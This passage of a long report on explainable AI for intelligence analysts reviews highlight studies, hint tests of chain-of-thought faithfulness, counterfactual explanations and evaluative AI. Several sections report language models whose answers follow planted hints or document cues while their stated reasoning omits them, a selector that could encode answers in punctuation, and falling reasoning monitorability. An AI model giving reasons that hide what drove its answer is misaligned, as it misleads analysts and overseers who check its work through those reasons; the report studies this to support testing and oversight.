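Another design avoids much of this argument by using two models. The first reads the whole document and selects a passage, and the second sees only that passage and makes the decision. If the first model passed on only "Have the crane ready", the analyst would know that the second could not have used the rest of the message. DeYoung and colleagues treat such rationales as faithful by construction.

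Restricting a model to the passages it selects can reduce its accuracy. On film reviews, a model restricted this way scored 0.860 on F1, a standard measure of accuracy, while a model that read the full text scored 0.970. On claim checking, the restricted model scored 0.877 and the full-text model 0.870, so the restriction did not lower the score there. These comparisons are rough because the models also differed in other ways.

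The guarantee also does not cover why the selector chose the passage. If developers train the two models together, the selector can determine the answer itself and encode it in its choice of passage. Hsia and colleagues give the example of a selector that outputs a full stop for one answer and a comma for the other. The second model would learn the code, and the analyst would see only a highlighted punctuation mark. Such a code is harder to spot when the selector passes on whole sentences, because a sentence always looks like evidence. Training the two models separately reduces the risk.

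### Experiments with people reading highlighted text

*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) reports an experiment in which online workers decided whether hotel reviews were genuine or invented. Half of the 1,600 reviews came from Tripadvisor, and people who had never stayed at the hotels wrote the other half. A simple word-weighting model classified 87 percent of the test reviews correctly. Each version of the experiment had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each.

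| What participants saw besides the review | Correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The model's answer | 61.9% |
| The model's answer and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| The model's answer and a statement that it was about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Highlights without the model's answer improved accuracy only slightly. When participants also saw the answer, the highlights seem to have improved accuracy by making them follow it. The model was much more accurate than the participants, so any increase in agreement made them more accurate. Highlighting random words also raised agreement, to 73.4 percent, compared with 78.7 percent for the real highlights. With the real highlights, participants followed the model's correct answers somewhat more often than its wrong ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

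Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, then tested which kinds of highlight help. All participants first had a short training session. Single-colour highlights did not significantly improve accuracy over no help. Two-colour highlights, with red for words that suggested an invented review and green for words that suggested a genuine one, raised accuracy above 70 percent. Adding the model's answer did not significantly improve it further, probably because participants could guess that answer from the balance of red and green. For intelligence software, this favours methods that give each word a positive or negative score, such as LIME and SHAP, over attention weights, which are never negative.

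The word "Chicago" was one of the strongest signs that a hotel review was fake, because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city instead of a particular place. Participants memorised this cue without understanding it. In a smaller interview study, all 12 people who saw worked examples were confused about why the software had highlighted certain words, and they made up their own reasons. An analyst who sees "Thursday" highlighted in an intercept could easily do the same, and the invented reason might then appear in a report as the analyst's own reasoning.

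Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, chose Wikipedia comments on which their model was often wrong, so participants could not do better simply by agreeing with it. The model was right on only 37.5 percent of the comments. The 480 participants predicted how many people in an earlier group had found each comment toxic, choosing one of four bands. Highlights marked the text the model identified as toxic.

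| What participants saw besides the comment | Correct | Rated too mild | Rated too toxic | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| The model's prediction | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |

Showing people the model's prediction slowed them down, and adding highlights removed the delay. Highlights from a simple list of offensive words worked as well as those from the neural network. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. *BiasX* (2023), a study with more than 450 participants, found that written explanations did help people recognise subtly toxic posts, but explanations written by a language model raise separate questions.

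Analysts are in a position more like that of Carton's participants than Lai and Tan's. When a subject is rare, most messages at the top of a ranked list are false alarms, so an analyst gains little from agreeing with the model. But analysts know the region and the language, which the experiments did not require of participants, so they could use highlights in ways the participants could not.

### The sentence outside the highlights

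Carton and colleagues found that highlights alone changed which mistakes people made. Participants underrated toxicity 35.3 percent of the time, up from 27.6 percent. The researchers presume that people concentrated on the highlighted words and gave less thought to the rest, which sometimes contained toxic text the model had missed.

The most important sentence in the message about the tubes mentions the irrigation company, which suggests that the tubes are water pipes and that somebody needs the crane to unload them. The software would not have highlighted that sentence, because it marks only text that raised the score. An analyst working through 150 messages may read "tubes" and "crane", recognise a familiar pattern and move on.

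The experiment does not show how often this would happen. Carton's participants made fewer false accusations with highlights, rating 13.3 percent of comments too toxic instead of 17.9 percent. But the comments were short and the researchers had not planted innocent explanations in them, so the study did not test this danger directly. A study with analysts would have to deliberately leave the exculpatory sentence outside the highlights and count how many analysts found it.

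Two-colour highlights could help by marking "irrigation" in green, but only if the model had learned that the word points away from weapons. A model that gave the word no weight would leave it unmarked. It would then be safer to require the analyst to read the whole message before anyone cites it, and to use the highlights only to decide which messages to open.

### Research for analysts on speech, translation and authorship

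Much of the public research on triage of intercepts comes from the Laboratory for Analytic Sciences, which the NSA supports at North Carolina State University. NC State's *How can A.I. Transform Voice Language Analysis?* (2024) describes design students' prototypes for analysts who listen to foreign speech, and notes that automatic speech recognition has added to those analysts' tasks. Because the real material is secret, the students worked with the Nixon White House tapes and an invented country, according to sashac's portfolio page, *LAS Partnership*. Another student's page, Planchart's *Visual Conventions*, describes a fictional analyst who sorts large volumes of speech and struggles to judge how certain the software's output is. These design exercises are evidence of what the laboratory considers a problem, but not of what works.

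Highlights on speech can mislead because the text model scores a transcript, which may contain errors. If the speech recogniser transcribes "tunes" as "tubes", the highlight correctly shows which word raised the score, even though nobody said that word. An analyst can catch this only by listening to the recording, so the highlight should link to that moment in the audio.

*AI Collaboration & Partnership* (2025), in the NSA's research magazine The Next Wave, describes a project with the laboratory and other partners on systems that retrieve documents and have a language model summarise them. The researchers extract statements about people, places and relationships from both the documents and the summary, and compare the two. A statement in the summary that matches nothing in the documents may be invented. This is a useful check on the summary, but it cannot show why the system retrieved those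 documents and not others. An analyst who sees every statement matched to a source may overlook that the system selected those sources.

IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency, worked on a harder version of triage in its MATERIAL programme, which began in October 2017 and was to last 47 months. Analysts were to type an English query, such as "air attack", and find relevant speech and text in languages like Pashto (IARPA, *MATERIAL*, 2022). The system also wrote an English summary of each document it returned. According to NIST's *Option Period 2 Evaluation Plan*, the summary was meant to show an English speaker why the document was relevant to the query, not to cover all its content.

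A translated summary explains a document's relevance to a reader who can't read the original, which makes it both more useful and harder to check. If the translation software rendered a phrase about an air-raid drill as "air attack", the mistake could both cause the system to retrieve the document and appear in the summary as proof of its relevance. An analyst would then see two reasons to trust the result, both from the same translation error. A linguist would have to check the original passage before anyone used the document as evidence.

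HIATUS, a later IARPA programme, aims to develop tools that identify who wrote a text, for instance to expose disinformation campaigns, and tools that hide the style of writers whom attribution could endanger. ODNI's *IARPA Kicks off Research Into Linguistic Fingerprint Technology* announced the programme on September 27, 2022. IARPA required explanations from the start. The US General Services Administration describes the aim as answering "What is the evidence of authorship?" as well as naming an author. One contractor's system considers the words a writer prefers and the writer's grammar, such as use of the passive voice (Charles River Analytics, *AUTHOR*).

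An analyst can check an explanation based on grammar by counting passive sentences in both texts, but the explanation may not reflect how the model matched them. Researchers partly funded by HIATUS report in The Next Wave that their model's representations of authors capture mostly style but also some topic, because someone who writes about teenage romance rarely also gives stock tips. If an anonymous post and a known writer both discuss irrigation, the model might match them on the subject while its explanation cites passive verbs. Alshomary's *Explainability for Authorship Attribution Analysis* describes work within HIATUS that targets this problem by interpreting such representations directly. To test a particular attribution, an analyst could compare the post with the writer's texts on other subjects.

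### Messages that nobody opens

MATERIAL systems wrote summaries only for the documents they judged relevant. A relevant document below the cut-off had no summary, and the analyst had no sign that it existed. Some systems set the cut-off themselves. *Beyond Ranked Lists* (Agarwal, Barry and colleagues, 2025) describes a MATERIAL system that returned a set of relevant documents instead of a ranked list. It outperformed the other teams in five of six test conditions in the programme's third phase. A set spares the analyst from deciding where to stop reading, but a ranked list lets a suspicious analyst read further down.

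The 19,850 unread messages in the weapons example are in the same position. Even people who see a low-scoring text are less inclined to doubt it than one with highlighted words. Carton's model did not highlight comments it classified as harmless, and when explanations were shown, participants agreed more with its harmless verdicts and less with its toxic ones.

LIME and SHAP also identify words that lowered a score, so software could explain why messages were rejected. Nobody has time to read 19,850 explanations, but a tester could run the method on a few thousand rejected messages and list the words that most often lowered scores. "Wheat" might be near the top, because most of the training messages that mentioned it came from farmers. The agency would then know that smugglers' messages about the harvest had a good chance of going unread, and it could retrain the model or set aside some of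 those messages for an analyst to read in full.

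## Reasons that language models give for their own answers

A language model may help analysts write up what they found in the highest-ranked images and messages. Suppose the quarry analyst gives one the launcher detection, the intercept about the tubes, notes on the earlier pictures and the report on the missile unit, and asks for a draft assessment. Her request begins "Regarding the launcher at the quarry". The model writes that the vehicle is very likely a launcher and gives three reasons: its eight wheels, the cleared pad and the missile unit nearby. These reasons are relevant, but the model might have reached its conclusion because the request already called the vehicle a launcher, and the draft would not show this.

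### How the model produces its reasons

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It passes all the text so far through its layers to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one, usually with some randomness. The numbers that produced the word "launcher" never appear in the text. If the analyst asks why the model chose that word, the model repeats this procedure with its answer and her question added to the text. Its training rewarded text that people found helpful and convincing, and the people judging that text could not see the computation. The model therefore tends to produce the reasons a person might give for thinking the vehicle is a launcher.

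Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can affect the answer because the model computes the answer partly from it. But the answer also depends directly on the original request, and the reasoning may leave out something in the request that affected the answer.

Highlights from a method such as LIME depend on how the model scores altered messages. A written reason has no such connection to the model's behaviour, so it can cite a word that had no influence or a fact that was in none of the documents. But it can also explain how one fact bears on another, which a highlight cannot do.

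*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, concludes that the reasons language models give for their own answers probably do not reflect genuine introspection. It also points out that the same model can explain the same input differently on different runs.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can test a model's stated reasons without looking inside the model. They add a hint to a question, check whether the answer changes to match it, and see whether the stated reasoning mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, they altered prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority, and found that these changes swayed the models although the models' reasoning never mentioned them.

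In 2025 the AI company Anthropic tested six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. Young reports that when a hint had influenced the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it 25 percent of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length did not indicate a full account.

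Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with each of the six hints. All six hints for a question pointed to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential only if the model changed its answer to the hinted one. Another language model then judged whether the first model's reasoning mentioned relying on the hint.

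faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

The sixth hint only moved the wrong answer to first place and rarely had any influence, so the figures here cover the other five. The answer changed to the hinted one in 10,276 of 29,880 runs, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of those cases. This rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across models and also varied with the kind of hint.

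| What the hint claimed | Influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had given this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| An expert believed this was the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata listed this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| A leaked answer key gave this answer | 79.4% |

The first two hints in the table most resemble what a drafting tool would encounter in an agency. The tool may well have last month's assessment in its files, and the request may reveal what a senior officer believes.

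How often models acknowledge hints depends heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8 percent of influential hints in Young's test, almost twice Anthropic's figure, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit and the grading was more lenient. A second grading method gave an overall rate of 82.6 percent on the same 10,276 cases, compared with 69.7 percent for the first. A supplier's faithfulness score therefore means little unless the supplier discloses the hints and the grading method.

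*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the reasoning text with the visible answer. In 55.4 percent of the cases where the answer followed the hint, the reasoning contained words related to the hint and the visible answer did not. In 11.8 percent, neither contained such words. For one model, none of the 819 visible answers mentioned the hint. Keyword matching is crude and can miss a paraphrase, but a gap this large suggests that an agency should store the reasoning text with every draft, if the supplier provides it.

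### Cues in retrieved documents

A drafting tool usually searches an agency's files and puts what it finds into the model's input. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether it matters where a cue comes from. They gave 15 open-weight models evidence of a person's preferences, such as political leanings, either in the user's message or in material that a software tool returned. They then measured how often an answer followed the preference although the reasoning did not state a decision to do so:

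silent adoption = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the decision)

If a model follows the cue in half its answers and acknowledges this in its reasoning for 40 percent of them, its rate of silent adoption is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 percent. For every model, this rate was higher when the cue came from the tool than when it came from the user's message, by 3 to 21 percentage points. Telling the models to attribute every influence to its source narrowed this gap for seven of them and widened it for four. For some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because silent adoption of cues in the user's message increased.

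The study covered opinions and answer styles, so the rates may not apply to factual judgments. But the quarry file could easily contain a similar cue, such as an email thread in which the commander's staff already refer to "the launcher".

### Incomplete reasons and false ones

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving out a hint may make an explanation incomplete without making it unfaithful. In their hint test on three small models, at least 80 percent of the reasoning did not mention the hint. When they replaced that reasoning with three dots, the answer often changed, so the reasoning had affected the answer. They also generated the reasoning many times for the same question. When the hint came from a professor, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it was close to 90 percent for one model but below 50 percent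 for the other two. Repeated attempts barely raised this chance when the hint was in metadata or in marks beside the answers.

They also found that a hint could act through reasoning that never mentioned it. This supports their claim that the reasoning is part of how the model reaches its answer, but it is a problem for the analyst, because the request's wording could have slanted the argument about wheels and pads and she would see only the argument.

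The best evidence in favour of stated reasons comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answer to a similar question, for instance about a patient of a different age. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, with other language models as the observers, and measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

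normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 79 percent with it, the explanation eliminates 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30 percent. The measured gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about it that other models lack.

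But between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were so misleading that every observer predicted the next answer wrongly. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should swerve. It chose to continue straight and kill four men instead of four women, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

It is unclear whether larger models will do better. Young found almost no relationship between size and performance, and Mayne and colleagues found one only in some model families. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), which tests whether a model can edit a text so that its own answer changes, reports a gain of 12 percentage points for each doubling in size.

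OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released in September with its GPT-6 Astra model, reports that Astra's monitorability, meaning how well overseers can detect problems by reading its reasoning, is lower than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) audits what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose and finds that none of them reports all five of the indicators it recommends, which include faithfulness. An agency that needs faithfulness figures for a particular model may have to run its own hint tests.

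### What written reasons do to readers

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested how written explanations affect readers. Its 308 participants each answered eight hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from a fictional language model that was wrong half the time. The study varied whether the model's response included an explanation and links to sources.

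| What the response contained besides the answer | Participants correct when the model was right | Participants correct when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made participants agree with the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. They also made participants less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When the model was wrong and gave no sources, 65.3 percent of participants who saw only the answer wanted to ask one, compared with 27.6 percent of those who saw an explanation. Sources helped participants reject wrong answers, although they opened a link in only about a quarter of the cases where they had one. The links led to real and mostly accurate pages, which is not always true of a language model's citations.

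The best format depends on how often the model is right and how bad each kind of mistake is. If the model is right 90 percent of the time, then on these figures, for every 100 questions, readers with explanations and sources would accept about one more wrong answer than readers with sources alone, but would reject about six fewer correct ones. Explanations would therefore be better overall unless accepting a wrong answer was at least seven times as bad as rejecting a correct one. In the earlier strike example it was ten times as bad, which would favour sources alone. But the participants were members of the public answering trivia questions, and analysts might check sources more often.

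Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil gave its population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million. Participants who saw a contradictory explanation were right 30.3 percent of the time, and those who saw a consistent one were right 16.7 percent of the time. If an agency uses software to polish its drafts, the software could remove such contradictions and leave the wrong conclusion in place.

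### Checking a drafted assessment

The quarry analyst can check most of what the draft states. She can open the cited report to confirm that it places a missile unit nearby, count the wheels in the picture, and consider whether a cleared pad is better evidence for a launcher than for a crane. If she has read the whole intercept, she can notice that the draft left out the irrigation company. But she cannot tell from the draft whether the judgment came from the wheels, the pad and the missile unit or from the phrase "the launcher at the quarry".

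Readers easily miss this limit. Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT before their main experiment, and nine thought its responses described somewhat faithfully how it had reached its answers.

An analyst can reasonably disregard what produced a judgment if she knows all the evidence, as she does with the quarry's few documents. ICD 203 requires sound reasoning in the product, and she makes the argument her own by verifying every step and adopting it. Human analysts also start from hunches and find their reasons later. These arguments are much weaker if the model drew on 300 documents and she has read only the six that the draft cites. A cue that determined the conclusion could also have determined which six documents the draft used. Every citation could then be accurate while the contrary evidence was among the other 294.

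The analyst can run a hint test. She could replace "the launcher" with "the vehicle" in her request and generate 20 drafts with each wording, because a single pair might differ by chance. If 18 drafts called a launcher very likely when the request said "the launcher" and only 7 did when it said "the vehicle", the wording strongly influenced the judgment. In any case, she should choose the likelihood term herself, since no document in the file can confirm the model's choice of "very likely".

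The US Air Force has started to consider how to test this systematically. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, the intelligence staff of an Air Force wing ask how to verify that language models meet ICD 203's requirements of objectivity, independence from political considerations and traceability to sources. They warn that identical inputs can produce different outputs and that a model may invent its sources, but they do not propose a method.

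Hint tests are well suited to checking the independence requirement. Testers could give a model each file twice, once with a covering note from a customer who favours a strike and once with a note from a customer who opposes it, and count how often the judgment changes. Traceability needs a different test, such as the NSA project's matching of statements to documents, and a model could pass that test and still fail the one for independence.

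### Reading the model's internal representations

Researchers can also look for the causes of an answer in the numbers inside the network. One tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict something, such as the final answer, from the larger model's internal numbers at a given point in its reasoning. If a probe can predict the answer after the first few sentences, the answer was probably already determined by then. According to Young, Boppana and colleagues reported in 2026 that this often happens, and that the models then generate further reasoning that doesn't affect the answer. Another tool, the logit lens, translates the numbers in the middle layers into words. Zaman and Srivastava used it to look for traces of a hint that the written reasoning never mentioned.

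For the quarry draft, a probe might show that the model had settled on a launcher before the evidence came up in its reasoning. To build the probe, the agency would need many drafts with known conclusions and access to the model's internal numbers, which companies that sell a model as an online service do not normally provide. A probe shows only that information is present in the network. To learn whether the model uses that information, researchers have to alter the internal numbers and see whether the answer changes.

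Some researchers also train models to give more faithful reasons. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that gains on one measure of faithfulness may not carry over to others. A model trained to mention every planted hint might therefore still omit an email thread that shaped its draft.

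## What would have to change for the judgment to change

The quarry analyst could test her drafting tool by replacing "the launcher" with "the vehicle" in her request and checking whether the judgment changed. Software can run the same kind of test on any model, trying many altered inputs to find the smallest change that alters the output. That change is called a counterfactual explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed it in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* for people who receive automated decisions. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year and tells her it would have agreed if she earned £45,000. She learns what she could change without learning how the model works.

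Analysts similarly name indicators, developments that would lead them to revise a judgment. In ICD 203, ODNI asks for indicators under three of the nine tradecraft standards: those on uncertainty, on separating information from judgments, and on alternative hypotheses. Where appropriate, a product should identify "indicators that, if detected, would alter judgments". An indicator can look identical on paper to a counterfactual explanation, but it is a claim about the world rather than about a model.

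### A mobilisation score

In an invented example, an agency watches an army on the far side of a river border. A model estimates the probability that the army is mobilising for an attack from three signs, each of which counts as 1 if analysts have reported it and 0 if they have not:

z = −3.2 + 1.5 × (bridging trucks) + 2.0 × (field hospital) + 1.0 × (leave cancelled)

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

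| Signs reported | z | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.3 | 0.79 |
| All except the field hospital | −0.7 | 0.33 |
| All except the bridging trucks | −0.2 | 0.45 |
| All except the leave order | 0.3 | 0.57 |

All three signs are present, and the agency issues a warning at 0.5 or above. It would not have issued one if either the hospital or the trucks had been absent, so each absence is a single-change counterfactual. The absence of the leave order is not one, because the probability would still be 0.57.

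The list depends on the agency's threshold. A threshold of 0.6 would add the leave order, and one of 0.4 would keep only the hospital. The agency could instead look for changes that would alter the likelihood term in its report. On ICD 203's scale, mobilisation would still be "likely" without the leave order, but the odds would be "roughly even" without the trucks, and mobilisation would be "unlikely" without the hospital.

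### Finding the nearest input

With three yes-or-no signs, the software can try all seven altered versions of the input. Most models have far too many inputs for that, so Wachter and colleagues turned the search into an optimisation. Training a model holds the data fixed and adjusts the weights. Their method holds the weights fixed and adjusts the data, looking for the altered input x′ that minimises

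λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, f is the model's score and y′ is the score that would change the decision. The squared term penalises an altered input x′ whose score misses the target, and d penalises one that is far from the original. The software raises λ step by step until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

The result depends on how the software measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes in all the features, after dividing each by how much that feature usually varies:

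d(x, x′) = Σ_k |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

MAD_k is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which is the typical gap between its values and their median. If the number of trucks at a depot typically varies by 30 and the number of trains a day by 2, a change of 15 trucks and a change of one train each count as 0.5. Using this measure tends to produce solutions that alter only a few features, which are easier to read. The measure does not work for rare yes-or-no signs such as a field hospital, because their median absolute deviation is zero. The mobilisation example therefore counts how many signs change.

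By that count, the hospital and the trucks tie, so software that displayed only one would mislead an analyst. Wachter and colleagues recommend starting the search from several random points and presenting a varied set of answers. This works for three signs but becomes unmanageable with the SKYNET model's 80 features, which can form 3,160 pairs. Somebody has to choose which counterfactuals the analyst sees, and that choice determines what she thinks the model's reasons are.

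The search can also propose things that cannot exist. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score, then searched for changes that would have given each student an average prediction. With a plain squared distance, the search gave race values such as 0.3 and −1.0, although the data allowed only 0 and 1. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, it proposed grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6. Their adjusted distance got rid of the absurd grades. A mobilisation model with more inputs could have a subtler version of this problem if, for instance, the software removed the field hospital but kept its 200 surgeons.

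In the adjusted results, both black students in the sample would have needed a different exam score and a different race to get a different prediction, which showed that the model's predictions depended on race. But a model may still use a feature that a counterfactual leaves unchanged. The leave order, for example, raised the probability from 0.57 to 0.79, though neither single-change counterfactual includes it.

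Images are harder still, because a search for the nearest image that the quarry detector would not classify as a launcher might change thousands of pixels too slightly for anyone to see. Researchers use almost the same technique to deliberately cause errors in image models. Wachter and colleagues concluded that counterfactuals would not be reliable explanations for images until researchers could better describe what separates a realistic image from an unrealistic one.

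### A change in the model and a change in the world

Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual describes only what a system believes, which "need not reflect reality". For example, somebody might consider a man trustworthy because he is a Capricorn. That belief would change if the man had been born under another sign, even though he would be just as honest.

Some philosophers place a condition on knowledge called sensitivity, which can be adapted to model-based judgments. For the mobilisation model, it means that if the army were not mobilising, the model would not report that it was. The counterfactual explanation shows only that if analysts had not reported a hospital, the model would not have reported a mobilisation. An analyst can rely on the warning only if the first statement is true, and the second does little to support it.

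The model's probability can change when the actual likelihood of an attack does not, because the model learned correlations. In its training data, field hospitals and attacks usually appeared together, so it gives hospitals a large weight. If cloud covers the site for a week, or the army moves the hospital from tents into a school, the hospital input changes from 1 to 0 and the probability falls from 0.79 to 0.33, although an attack is as likely as before. A signed ceasefire, which any competent analyst would list among her indicators, would leave the probability at 0.79 because the model has no input for ceasefires.

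The model also changes one sign while holding the others constant, but an army's signs usually change together. A general who calls off an attack sends the hospital home, returns the trucks to their depots and restores leave. If only the hospital leaves, the general may just be replacing a worn-out unit. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out such connections because an accurate model of causes is difficult to build and to explain to a lay person. They also wanted to help people check the data behind a decision for mistakes, and considering each item separately makes sense for that purpose.

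Checking the data is also the best use of counterfactuals for an analyst. The mobilisation warning depends most on the report of the field hospital, so she should verify that report first. If the tents turn out to house a kitchen, the model's probability drops to 0.33 and the warning is no longer justified. She should not copy the counterfactual into her product as an indicator unless she has her own reasons to think the hospital's departure would be significant.

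### What an opponent could do with it

Leaking a counterfactual is damaging because an adversary can use it to change the model's output. A loan applicant who raises her income to £45,000 has probably become better able to repay the loan, but an army that learns the hospital is decisive can hide it and attack anyway. It could also pitch empty hospital tents behind troops on an exercise, which would raise the score from 0.33 to 0.79 and might provoke a costly alert.

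Indicators can leak too, but an analyst can choose ones that are hard to hide or fake. The formula for the nearest input doesn't account for that difficulty. An agency could change the formula to count easy deceptions as small changes, so that the search would show which decisions an opponent could reverse most easily. Those results would be more useful to a tester than to an analyst.

### Evidence for and against each hypothesis

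In *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues that explaining a recommendation is the wrong kind of help, however good the explanation. He contrasts two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what he thinks you should do and why. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it. Miller holds that most explainable AI resembles Bluster. A counterfactual explanation can show why the model did not choose another answer, but it gives no reasons why that answer might be right.

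He calls his alternative evaluative AI. The software may narrow the options but need not recommend one, and the person chooses which hypotheses to examine. In his sketch of a tool for diagnosing skin lesions, the software reduces seven possible diagnoses to three. For one type of cancer, it lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and bleeding as evidence in favour, and its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working tool of this kind for images. For the quarry, such a tool could show the evidence for a crane next to the evidence for a launcher.

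Intelligence analysts will recognise much of this from analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), a method Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst lists the plausible hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, and marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. She disregards items that fit every hypothesis equally well and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. She then asks how the conclusion would change if a few critical items were wrong, the same question a counterfactual search answers for a model. Finally, she names developments to watch for.

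Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, calculate the evidence with a measure called weight of evidence:

weight of evidence for h from x = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

This is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio used earlier for the launcher detector. Taking logarithms lets us add the weights of separate items, provided the items are independent. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. The table below uses invented probabilities and treats a large exercise as the only alternative to an attack.

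| Sign | Probability if an attack is coming | Probability if it is an exercise | Weight for an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging trucks | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Field hospital | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Leave cancelled | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| Fresh blood delivered | 0.70 | 0.07 | 2.30 |

The leave order, which was missing from the single-change counterfactuals, is the best of the three reported signs for telling an attack from an exercise, and the trucks are useless for this. The mobilisation model could still give the trucks a weight of 1.5 if its developers had trained it mostly on attacks and ordinary weeks, because trucks do separate those. The table also includes an indicator that the model lacks, blood supplies, which an army has little reason to send to an exercise because they spoil. Many of the probabilities in such a table would be guesses, because few armies have mobilised for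 war in recent decades.

In ACH the analyst judges each item of evidence herself, while in Miller's evaluative AI the software supplies the evidence, which can be as unfaithful or mistaken as any other output. Miller also wants tools to follow the intuition of experts, who usually pick out one or two options quickly. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who formed an early view and then looked for evidence against it did best, ahead of those who kept an open mind about everything. ACH instead makes the analyst consider all the hypotheses together because her first choice may be wrong.

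*Before the Action* (2026) tests 15 language models on 988 cases. The models generate hypotheses and can choose among 12 structured analytic techniques, including ACH. Another language model judges the results, so the benchmark measures the hypotheses, not whether they help an analyst.

### Experiments with hypothesis-driven support

Le and colleagues asked 302 lay participants to judge whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. The model was wrong on half of the twelve houses. One group saw the model's recommendation and the evidence for it, a second saw only that evidence, and a third saw evidence for and against all three price levels. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a participant's stated probability and the outcome.

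| Measure | Recommendation and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence on every hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Matched the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Differed from the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |

People shown evidence on every hypothesis had the best Brier score and took no longer. But if people behaved the same way with a more accurate model, recommendations would lead to fewer mistakes than this evidence once the model was right about three-quarters of the time, or even less often. When the researchers repeated the task with 95 other people, the evidence for one house favoured the wrong price, so everyone who saw evidence on every hypothesis got that house wrong.

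Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such benefit. His 375 participants in Germany estimated whether four people earned more than the median income. One group could click to see evidence for and against. Its average Brier score was 0.230, the worst of five groups, compared with 0.200 for people without AI and 0.173 for people who saw only a recommendation, although the differences were not statistically significant. The group also took about ten seconds longer per case than people without AI. Only 63 percent of the group opened the evidence in every round, even though all but three of more than 100 people at one of Miller's talks had said they would prefer Prudence, the friend who offers this kind of evidence.

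In Benk and Miller (2026), *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, 290 participants decided whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, with help from AI outputs that were right 70 percent of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers also measured how much evidence people required before answering yes:

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

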